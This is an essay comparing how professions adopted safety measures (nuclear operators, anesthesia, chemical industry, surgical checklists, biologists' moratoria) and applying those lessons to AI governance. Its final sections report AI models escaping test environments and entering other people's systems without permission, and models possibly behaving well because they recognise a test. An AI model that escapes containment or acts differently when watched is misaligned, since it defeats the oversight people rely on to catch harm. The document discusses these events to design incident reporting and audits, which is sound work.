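Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers who disclose a conflict may feel that they have given fair warning and are free to exaggerate. They may also exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect, but the people they advise don't discount the advice enough.

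Suppose an engineer believes that a plant has a 4 percent chance of a leak each year, but would tell the town 3 percent to please the plant's owner. If the engineer has to disclose who is paying, and expects the town to add one percentage point to correct for bias, the engineer might say 2 percent. If the town then adds only half a point, it will settle on 2.5 percent, which is further from the engineer's real estimate than the 3 percent it would have accepted without the disclosure.

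Other experiments have had mixed results. Cary Deck and Dustin Tracy had advisers with a conflict of interest tell clients about the value of jars of coins. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, they warn that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and norms reduced the harm in some experiments, but reply that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the reply is a good one. Most of the trainee doctors in Steinman's survey thought drug companies did not influence them, and a patient would find it hard to correct for a bias that the doctor sincerely denies.

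The bad effect of disclosure therefore doesn't rest on a single experiment, but how often it happens outside a laboratory is uncertain.

### Self-affirmation

If professionals reject evidence of harm because it threatens their identity, making them feel more secure might help them accept it. *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000) tested this idea, known as self-affirmation, on students with strong views on the death penalty. Some students wrote about a quality they valued in themselves, such as a sense of humour, while others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. Each student then read a persuasive, made-up report that argued against their own position. Those who had written about themselves were more persuaded. This first experiment had 72 participants, and the paper reports similar results from two more.

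Later experiments on political subjects mostly failed to find the benefit of self-affirmation. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, Lyons, Farhart and colleagues (2021) pooled 11 experiments that eight research teams ran between 2008 and 2016. Among the people whose identity the subject should have threatened most, the average effect was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the margin of error allowed for an effect of about 0.01 at most.

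The later experiments applied the idea in new ways rather than repeating the first study exactly, so they don't prove that the original result was wrong. But they make it hard to recommend self-affirmation to a profession, particularly since the original participants were students and the later experiments were about politics.

### Why a named patient does more than a principle

The letters and comparison e-mails gave clinicians facts about their own work that they probably didn't have: a patient had died, or colleagues prescribed far fewer antibiotics. By contrast, 100 of the 105 professional developers in the ACM experiment already thought that ethical behaviour was important for success in an organization, so a list of principles had little to add.

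Personal information isn't enough on its own, though. According to NIH, earlier letters telling doctors that they prescribed a lot of opioids had not changed their behaviour. The later letter was about a particular person's death and came from a medical examiner, whose finding on the cause is hard to dispute.

The evidence on repeating feedback is less clear. Habits often slipped after feedback stopped, which is a reason to continue it, but the review by Ivers and colleagues found smaller gains in trials that gave feedback repeatedly, which may be because researchers repeated it for the habits that were hardest to change. In Los Angeles, the letter with a plan had a larger advantage among clinicians who received several letters, but only 41 did, and they received more because more of their patients had died.

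The contrast between codes and letters also partly reflects a difference in method. The developer study used answers to questions about an imaginary job, while the clinician study used prescriptions recorded in a database. A fairer test would give some developers a code of ethics and others an account of harm their own product had caused, then examine the software they wrote.

The clinicians also had the power to act on what they learned, which the software engineers Widder interviewed often lacked. A clinician who gets a letter can write a smaller prescription the same day without asking anybody. Volkswagen's engineers objected to their managers about the cheating software, but the cars went on sale with it.

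## Which institutions have made a profession more careful?

A letter or a code of ethics does little to help people like Volkswagen's engineers, whose managers make the decisions. Several professions have instead changed the conditions their members work under, through inspections, compulsory standards, limits on sales visits or agreements not to do certain work. There is enough evidence to compare six of these attempts.

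### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged one company's reactor but hurt the whole nuclear industry. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked to other dangerous industries for lessons about oil, writes that the public reaction stopped nuclear power from expanding in the United States for more than thirty years. A utility could lose business because of an accident at another company's plant, even if it ran its own plants perfectly.

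After the Three Mile Island accident, a panel appointed by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, and the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which audits plants and accredits training programmes. Claims Journal (2010) attributes its influence to private, highly critical peer review and the involvement of chief executives. The chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, where those whose plants perform poorly tell the others what they are doing about it. In one closed session they see all the operators ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Michael Morris, who chaired the power company that owned the Cook nuclear station in Michigan, said he always knew what was going on at its two reactors but was less sure about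 two of his coal-fired units in Ohio.

Joseph Rees's account of the system, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the executives' sense that one bad operator could ruin them all. This gave each of them a selfish reason to inspect the others strictly and share what they had learned. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

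Insurance could add a financial penalty for poor safety. After the BP spill in 2010, the oil commission considered a drilling-safety body, modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO, that might share its evaluations with insurers, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). It is less clear how much insurance has made nuclear operators more careful, and according to Claims Journal, INPO's effectiveness does not come from costly penalties.

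American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after the Three Mile Island accident and more than 90 percent of the time by the late 2000s. Utility officials credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for much of the increase. The increase is some evidence of safety, because a plant that seldom breaks down runs more, but a plant can also run more by putting off repairs. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues provide better evidence. They estimated from near misses that the risk of a core melt fell a hundredfold.

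It is hard to tell how much of that fall INPO caused, because the regulator and the utilities' engineers were responding to the same accident at the same time. Nearly all the firms also joined at once, and *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, points out that such industries have no group of non-members to compare with the members.

Outside critics also found serious problems long after 1979. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing at 62 or more plants, some of which the regulator had called "resolved" as early as 1978. An older report that the Union of Concerned Scientists put online in 2019 describes problems at a sample of monitored plants. Workers and government inspectors found some of them, and others became obvious when equipment broke, but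 the plants' internal auditors found none. Worker mistakes and poor procedures, which INPO is supposed to address, accounted for 79 percent of the problems. Both groups were campaigning for stricter regulation, but their counts help balance the executives' praise for their own system.

### Anesthesia

Insurers played a much clearer role in anesthesia. In the early 1980s, about two in every 10,000 patients given anesthesia died, according to Medical Economics, often because doctors had no reliable way to measure things like breathing and carbon dioxide. Anesthesiologists make up about 4 percent of American physicians, but nearly 8 percent of closed malpractice claims in 1970 were against them, and their insurance premiums rose sharply.

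Harvard's hospitals insured themselves against malpractice, and the insurer began asking whether anesthetists could have prevented the worst accidents. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues recount in *From the Literature* (1987) that those questions led the anesthesia department to form a committee. The committee wrote detailed minimum rules for monitoring patients during operations and made them compulsory at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals. In *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), it reported that it had expected resistance and met none. It had chosen requirements that any hospital could afford, and colleagues who were paying high premiums had reason to welcome them.

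The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards in 1986. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) calls them the first minute-to-minute requirements for daily practice in modern health care. Anesthetists came to rely especially on the pulse oximeter, which clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. With these devices, an anesthetist soon notices if a patient has stopped breathing or a tube is in the wrong place.

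By the end of 1990 many insurers had cut anesthetists' premiums because they were paying out less on claims. According to *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990), some also gave discounts to those who followed the national standards. Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so their decisions are fairly good evidence that injuries or lawsuits had fallen. But in some places premiums were falling for all kinds of doctors, and insurers who give a discount for following a standard are partly predicting that it will work.

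The evidence on deaths and injuries is thinner. Eichhorn found 11 major accidents caused by anesthesia alone in more than a million operations at the nine Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. He judged eight of them preventable, because the patient had not received enough air or oxygen. Only one of the 11 accidents happened after the hospitals adopted the standards.

The numbers are small enough that this difference could be due to chance. If a fifth of the operations took place after the standards and the standards made no difference, there would still be about a one in three chance that the later period had no more than one of the 11 accidents. Zeitlin, whose letter the profession's safety newsletter published as *Result of Standards Cited as Unclear So Far*, was among those who doubted at the time that the benefit was proven.

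The size of the fall also depends on what people count. The Harvard figure of eleven accidents in a million operations is about 18 times lower than two deaths in 10,000, though most of those accidents happened before the standards existed. It covers only harm that anesthesia alone caused, while broader counts may include very sick patients who died for several reasons. Comparing an old broad count with a new narrow one would show a large improvement even if nothing had changed. Anesthesia very probably did become much safer, but new drugs, better training and better equipment arrived in the same years, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects from those of the standards.

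### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, also followed a disaster. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Canadian chemical companies launched the programme the next year. The American industry's trade association adopted it at the end of the decade. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. An accident at one company could therefore damage the reputation of the others, much as it could among the nuclear utilities.

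Members had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices but set no targets for results. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a member but never had.

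King and Lenox used the emissions that American plants must report to the government, weighted by how toxic each chemical was. They found that firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half in the years they studied, but members improved no faster than non-members. In one analysis members improved more slowly, and in another, which mainly tracked companies that joined or left, there was no significant difference.

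A fair comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If the firms that join are the ones struggling most to cut pollution, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for something that makes a company join without directly affecting the plant being studied. For example, strict regulators in New Jersey might push a company to join Responsible Care, which would also enrol its Louisiana plant, where those regulators have no influence on pollution.

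"Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?", a study of 3,278 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001, estimated that membership in the industry's Responsible Care programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimate puts members' plants roughly four years behind where they would otherwise have been, but their emissions did not necessarily rise. The result depends on the method, though neither the study nor an earlier draft of it found that the programme reduced pollution. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee and increases of 7 to 9 percent in only a few versions of the analysis.

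The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69 percent. A second method, which paired members with similar non-members, gave a smaller cut of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 percent on the same baseline. The true effect could be anywhere between the two estimates.

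The difference between pollution and accidents makes sense if the members were protecting their reputation. An explosion makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company, while slightly excessive emissions from one plant do not. King and Lenox suggest that an association whose members share only a reputation can protect them by changing public opinion without changing how the plants operate. This may also explain why the oil spill commission described the programme as a success based on peer pressure, with executives from leading firms pressing the weaker firms to improve at industry meetings. Those meetings took place, but emissions data are better evidence of their effect than the executives' accounts.

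In response to the criticism, the industry said in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, 2002). It went further from 2005, when independent auditors began inspecting members' headquarters and plants, and every member had to pass by the end of 2007 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

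Certification seems to have changed very little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. This is probably because auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, so a company with modest goals and tidy records could pass. By 2002 the law also mandated about three-quarters of the programme's original requirements, up from 13 percent in 1988, which left less for a voluntary scheme to add.

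King has since become more hopeful. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says that successful schemes rely on outside pressure, impartial checks, and forums where members can revise the rules. He also says that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care improve. The certification results suggest that impartial checks are not enough if nobody checks the outcome.

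### The surgical checklist

In 2009 Haynes, Weiser and colleagues published a trial of a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). The surgical team confirms aloud before, during and after an operation that it has taken basic steps, such as giving antibiotics. Complications fell from 11 to 7 percent of operations, and hospital deaths from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. The WHO estimated that the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. Within weeks the British health service began a national programme, and almost 6,000 hospitals around the world used the checklist or expressed interest in it.

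From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the months before and after each hospital introduced one. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, which is about what one would expect by chance if the checklist had no effect.

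The largest reduction in deaths compatible with the Ontario data is about 20 percent, which rules out anything like the halving of deaths in the original trial. The checklist may still have had some effect. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 lives in total over the three months that the researchers measured at each hospital.

One plausible explanation for the difference is that the original trial exaggerated the benefit. It compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, without a control group, and staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care. Hospitals that try a checklist and see an improvement are also more likely to publish their results than those that see none.

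The other explanation is that Ontario's surgeons had the checklist but often didn't use it properly. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported, and doctors greatly overstate how often they clean their hands. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought the figures implausible, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital with a compulsory checklist, staff completed it fully in only 39 percent of operations. Patients whose teams completed it were much less likely to die than patients before the checklist was introduced, while those whose teams ignored it were more likely to die. Urbach's team suspects that much of this increase comes from selection, since surgeons may skip the checklist when a patient is bleeding to death.

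Ontario also required no team training, whereas most of the studies that matched the original result had combined the checklist with training or a much broader safety programme. Scotland's experience supports this explanation. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of more than five million hospital admissions there between 2000 and 2014. Deaths among surgical patients fell by 36.6 percent in relative terms, with no such improvement among other patients. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, so the fall can't be credited to the list alone.

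South Carolina tried to address half-hearted use of the list with a voluntary, twelve-part programme, which *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes. Each hospital that joined formed a team of clinicians and executives to lead the change. The list was much the same in all these places, but the people who had to use it had more say over how they used it.

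### Limits on drug company visits

Doctors tend to believe that drug companies' sales visits influence their colleagues but not themselves, so warning them about the visits is unlikely to help much. Between 2006 and 2012, several American teaching hospitals restricted the visits instead. Larkin, Ang and colleagues studied 19 of these hospitals in five states in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (2017).

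One study compared 2,126 doctors at 19 medical centres that restricted drug promotion by sales representatives with 24,593 similar doctors whose hospitals had no such policy. It used more than 16 million prescriptions for eight types of drug. Before the restrictions, the average drug that sales representatives were promoting had 19.3 percent of the prescriptions for its type. Afterwards, its share fell by 1.67 percentage points more than it did among the comparison doctors, or about a twelfth of its earlier share. The share of drugs that nobody was promoting rose by 0.84 points.

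The results behind this average differed widely between hospitals. Eleven centres restricted gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and had a way of enforcing the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of them, but at only one of the eight centres that lacked at least one of these measures. If the type of policy made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

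The hospitals chose their own policies, however, and those that wrote strict ones may already have had leaders and staff who distrusted the industry. Enforcement was also introduced together with the other two measures, so it may not have caused the effect. A rule can't work if nobody knows about it, and according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at two Californian universities could describe their own institution's policy on conflicts of interest.

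Larkin and colleagues did not measure how the change in prescriptions affected patients' health. Promoted drugs tend to be newer and more expensive, so the shift probably saved money, but some patients may have missed a drug that was better for them. An editorial quoted in Psychiatric News (2017) warns that sales visits also teach doctors about new drugs, and that hospitals that ban the visits should replace them with something else. Companies may also have reached doctors in other ways. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* describes representatives who combine visits with digital contact, which a rule limiting access to the building would not stop.

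### Biologists who held back

In the cases so far, people changed their practice after somebody had been harmed or had sued, or after money had visibly influenced doctors. Biologists have twice tried to act before any harm occurred. By the early 1970s they could join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he held off because colleagues were worried. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments until they understood the dangers better.

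The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous, and not to do the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into rules for the laboratories it funded. Riskier experiments required sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants.

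Over the next few years, experiments found no sign of the feared dangers. The funder began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed only ordinary precautions. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the episode had been an overreaction.

No outbreak has ever been traced to this research, but that can't show that the pause worked, because the same would be true if the research had never been dangerous. The episode shows that scientists in a competitive field can stop for several months when asked, at least when the pause covers a few well-defined experiments and the request comes from the people best placed to do them. The scientists also kept control of the rules, which critics have seen as a way to keep lawmakers out.

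The second attempt concerns mirror bacteria. Many molecules of life, such as proteins and DNA, could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but natural organisms use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, and nobody has made one. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund and chose mirror bacteria as a strong candidate, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

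Less than six years later, in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science against making mirror bacteria. They thought that someone could build the bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and that immune systems in people, animals and plants might fail to stop them. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working toward the technology. Self-interest or professional identity can't easily explain why those members would argue against their own research.

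Scientists who support the proposed ban on creating mirror life give up less than it might seem, because mirror bacteria are at least a decade away and the ban would leave most current work alone. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning about mirror life, also co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, which could make long-lasting drugs. He told BBC Science Focus that scientists have neither the "ingredients" nor the "recipe" for mirror life. Supporting the ban would become harder if the next useful step in drug research were also a step toward a living mirror cell.

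Scientists have since mostly agreed about the danger but not on what to do about it:

- In February 2025 nearly 100 experts at a conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution.
- Britain's main research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports.
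- In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, called for an international code of conduct and for voluntary commitments from scientists and funders.
- In February 2026 the World Health Organization published answers to common questions, which warn of catastrophic harm, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026).

None of these is binding. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told The Biologist that he was disappointed that there had been no immediate moratorium. Gizmodo reported that at a 2025 conference in Manchester, some attendees wanted to abandon the idea of mirror life while others wanted to continue under restrictions.

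Some scientists also doubt that the danger is as great as the warning implied. An immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) thought the warning said too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many existing drugs that might work. Ruslan Medzhitov, one of the scientists behind the warning, is also a leading immunologist, so experts in the subject disagree. If the sceptics are right, biologists will have given up very little by following the moratorium. But it carries no penalty for those who break it, so it may not be enough if the sceptics are wrong.

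### What the successful cases share

The table compares the six cases on four features that could explain their results.

| | Do peers who share the loss inspect? | Can people count the outcome? | Is there a sanction? | Did practitioners write the rules? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Yes | Partly, from near misses | Ranking before peers, then the regulator | Yes | Much safer, cause uncertain |
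| Anesthesia | No, but they share an insurer | Yes, injuries and claims | Compulsory rules, premiums | Yes | Safer, by a disputed amount |
| Responsible Care | No, self-assessment, then auditors | Yes, emissions and accidents | Expulsion, never used | Yes | Pollution no better, accidents perhaps fewer |
| Checklist in Ontario | No | Yes, deaths | Publication of self-reported use | Mostly not | No clear change |
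| Limits on sales visits | No | Yes, prescriptions | Yes, at the strictest centres | Each centre wrote its own | Small change, mostly at the strictest centres |
| Biologists' restraint | Informally | No | Loss of grants from 1976, none for mirror life | Yes | Unknown |

Sanctions have the best evidence behind them. Responsible Care and the nuclear utilities' program both began after a disaster that damaged a whole industry, but only the utilities faced real consequences for falling behind. The teaching hospitals that enforced their rules were also far more likely to see a change. The penalty doesn't have to be large. A utility chief executive who has to explain a bad ranking to a room of rivals loses no money, but Morris described these meetings as far more serious than those of any other organization he belonged to.

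Measuring outcomes is useful only if someone is accountable for them. The public could look up any chemical plant's emissions, but the codes didn't require members to meet any particular level. Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they used the checklist, not how many patients died, and nearly all of them reported using it almost every time. The anesthetists' insurer, by contrast, paid for each injury, so it had a direct interest in knowing the true number.

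Inspection by peers who share the loss has strong support from only one case, because no other case in the table really used it. Peers know where a plant is likely to hide its problems, and they suffer if they are too lenient. The outside auditors who certified chemical companies knew less about each plant and had nothing to lose from its pollution, and their visits made no measurable difference.

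Practitioners seem more willing to accept rules they wrote themselves. Harvard's anesthetists, for example, accepted theirs without resistance. INPO still works this way, and an industry advisory group helped its staff draw up *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. Practitioners know which precautions are practical, but they also know which are easy, and when the chemical companies wrote their own codes, they made them easy to meet.

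These conclusions rest on six cases, too few for me to separate the effects of the four features statistically, and the people who chose the features already knew how the cases had turned out. A case from outside the table is a useful check. According to the oil spill commission, the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After the Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up a safety system called SUBSAFE within 54 days, and by the time of the commission's report no submarine with a SUBSAFE certificate had been lost. One authority runs the ships' budgets and schedules, a second approves the designs and a third enforces the safety rules, so the officer who wants a ship finished on time cannot also declare it safe. Lost submarines are easy to count, and withholding a certificate is a real sanction. The inspectors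 belong to the same navy as the crews, though they are not on board.

The Navy and the nuclear utilities also had advantages that most professions lack. King and Lenox note that INPO had few members, that regulation limited economic competition between them and that a government agency backed it. The agency and INPO still work closely, and together they wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but cannot replace it. Firms in an industry with many fierce competitors would find it harder to hold each other accountable, because a firm that slowed down to fix a problem could lose customers to the firms inspecting it.

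## Which of these measures could work for AI?

AI has fewer leading firms than the nuclear industry had utilities, which should make it easier for them to police one another. But the utilities mostly sold electricity in separate, regulated territories, while AI companies sell much the same product to the same customers. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin compares OpenAI and Anthropic's position to a prisoner's dilemma. Neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't use the time to get ahead.

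### Asking researchers to write down the risks

The first attempts to change AI researchers' norms focused on papers and grants. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, including any harm it might do. A year later the organizers replaced the statement with a checklist that included a question about harmful effects. The closest precedent is the early form of Responsible Care, in which chemical companies assessed themselves. NeurIPS had even less power than those companies, because they run their own plants, while a conference cannot control how people use a method after publication. Authors also wrote their statements after finishing the research, too late to change much.

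Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review took place earlier, before researchers could receive money from the university's AI grant programme. Applicants had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them, then discuss the plan with a faculty panel. This resembles the recombinant DNA rules of the 1970s, under which a laboratory could lose its grants. The threat of losing funding works on people who need grants, but frontier labs pay for their own research, so no university panel would have reviewed the models that broke out of their tests in 2026.

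### What can people count?

People can count some harms from AI, as anesthetists and their insurer could count injuries. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 168 incidents in 2023, 281 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on an internet forum. The incidents include teenagers' suicides in which chatbots were implicated and discrimination by algorithms used in hiring and lending.

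The increase is hard to interpret because people used AI much more in 2025 than in 2023 and journalists paid more attention to it. Anesthetists could divide their accidents by the number of operations. The equivalent figure for AI is how often people use each system for each purpose, and only the companies have it.

Research on how AI affects people would help, but there is little of it. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that the field needs more of this evidence, yet studies often use language models to simulate human reactions. Technical researchers tended to value research on human subjects less than their colleagues did. Present harms from AI could therefore meet the first condition, but researchers have not yet counted most of them.

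Measures that rely on past harm cannot work for the gravest AI hazards, such as extinction. The letters that made doctors prescribe fewer opioids each described a real patient's death, but no lab could receive a letter about an extinction it had caused. Insurance fails too, because an insurer has no past claims from which to set a premium and could not pay if the worst happened.

Some critics conclude that the profession should concentrate on the harms AI already causes. O'Donovan's team found that researchers worried more about misuse, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that societies should mainly build up their resilience to it. The history of other professions gives the critics some support, since measures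 have worked best on harms that people could count. But the harms people can count aren't necessarily the worst, and a rule about reporting incidents can help with both present harms and larger future ones. If a model breaks into another company's computers, for example, the break-in is a harm in itself and possibly a warning of a much larger one.

### Near misses

Because core melts are rare, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimated how dangerous each near miss was. AI companies have begun to produce similar records. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other people's systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents.

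Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs report 40 such escapes in a year. Analysts judge that each had a 1 in 10 chance of not being noticed in time, and that an unnoticed escape would have had a 1 in 50 chance of doing grave damage. They can then estimate the rate of grave accidents without waiting for one to happen: 40 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 0.08 a year, or about one every twelve years.

The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that 1 in 50 escapes would cause grave damage. Reactor analysts could base many of their figures on records of pumps and valves, but nobody has records of what stops an escaped model from doing such damage. If the true figure is 1 in 5, the estimated risk is ten times too low. The trend is more reliable than the estimate itself. If escapes fall from 40 to 20 and nothing else changes, the risk has halved, whether the true figure is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5. But something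 else usually does change, because each generation of models is more capable than the one before.

Reports are also useful without any calculations. They can show which safeguard worked, such as the victim's own detection in the Hugging Face breach, and whether the same cause keeps recurring. A lab that has disclosed four escapes may start comparing the fifth with the fourth, as NASA's engineers compared each burnt O-ring with the last. An outside reader with the whole series is better placed to notice this.

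The method's worst flaw is that it misses events nobody detects. If models behave well because they recognize a test, reports will become rarer while the danger grows.

Public monitors already keep lists of warnings. The OECD separates AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which plausibly could. It lists *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) as a hazard because no one had yet broken into anything. But public monitors depend on what companies choose to disclose, unless the law requires disclosure.

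### Three state laws

Three American states now require the largest AI developers to disclose more, as The Paypers (2026) explains in *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days.
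- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first state law to do so.

A reporting rule might have prevented some of the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Its maker, AECL, told a hospital in Yakima that there had apparently been no similar cases, though it had investigated one in Ontario months earlier. If AECL had been required to report each suspected overdose within 15 days, regulators could have known of several before the first accident in Tyler.

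The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a company reports only what it recognizes as an incident, and AECL did not believe its machine could overdose anyone. Second, a burned patient can complain to a doctor or a court, but the only evidence of a model's misbehaviour may be in the developer's own logs. California's protection for whistleblowers may therefore matter as much as its reporting deadline.

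The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's sales at the revenue where New York's law begins to apply, and far less for the leading labs. But nuclear executives felt pressure when they had to explain a poor ranking to their rivals, even though they lost no money. Publicity could put some of the same pressure on a lab that has to report more incidents than its competitors, although it also gives the lab a reason to look less hard for incidents.

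The closest precedent for Illinois's audits is the certification of chemical plants after 2005, which made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. Chemical companies had to be audited to belong to a trade association, whereas the Illinois audits will be required by law. Making audits compulsory may achieve little if the auditors check only that a company follows its own framework, because a company with a modest framework would still pass.

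### The White House accord

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026 is the closest thing AI has to INPO, the utilities' institute. It calls for controls on what models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and a committee of independent directors to oversee everyone involved. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

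This looks much like Responsible Care with auditors. It could work better, because an auditor can test an AI company's controls by attacking them. For example, the auditor can tell a model to break out of a sealed computer and see whether it succeeds, whereas a chemical inspector cannot try to make a storage tank explode. Such an audit would measure how well the controls work rather than check paperwork.

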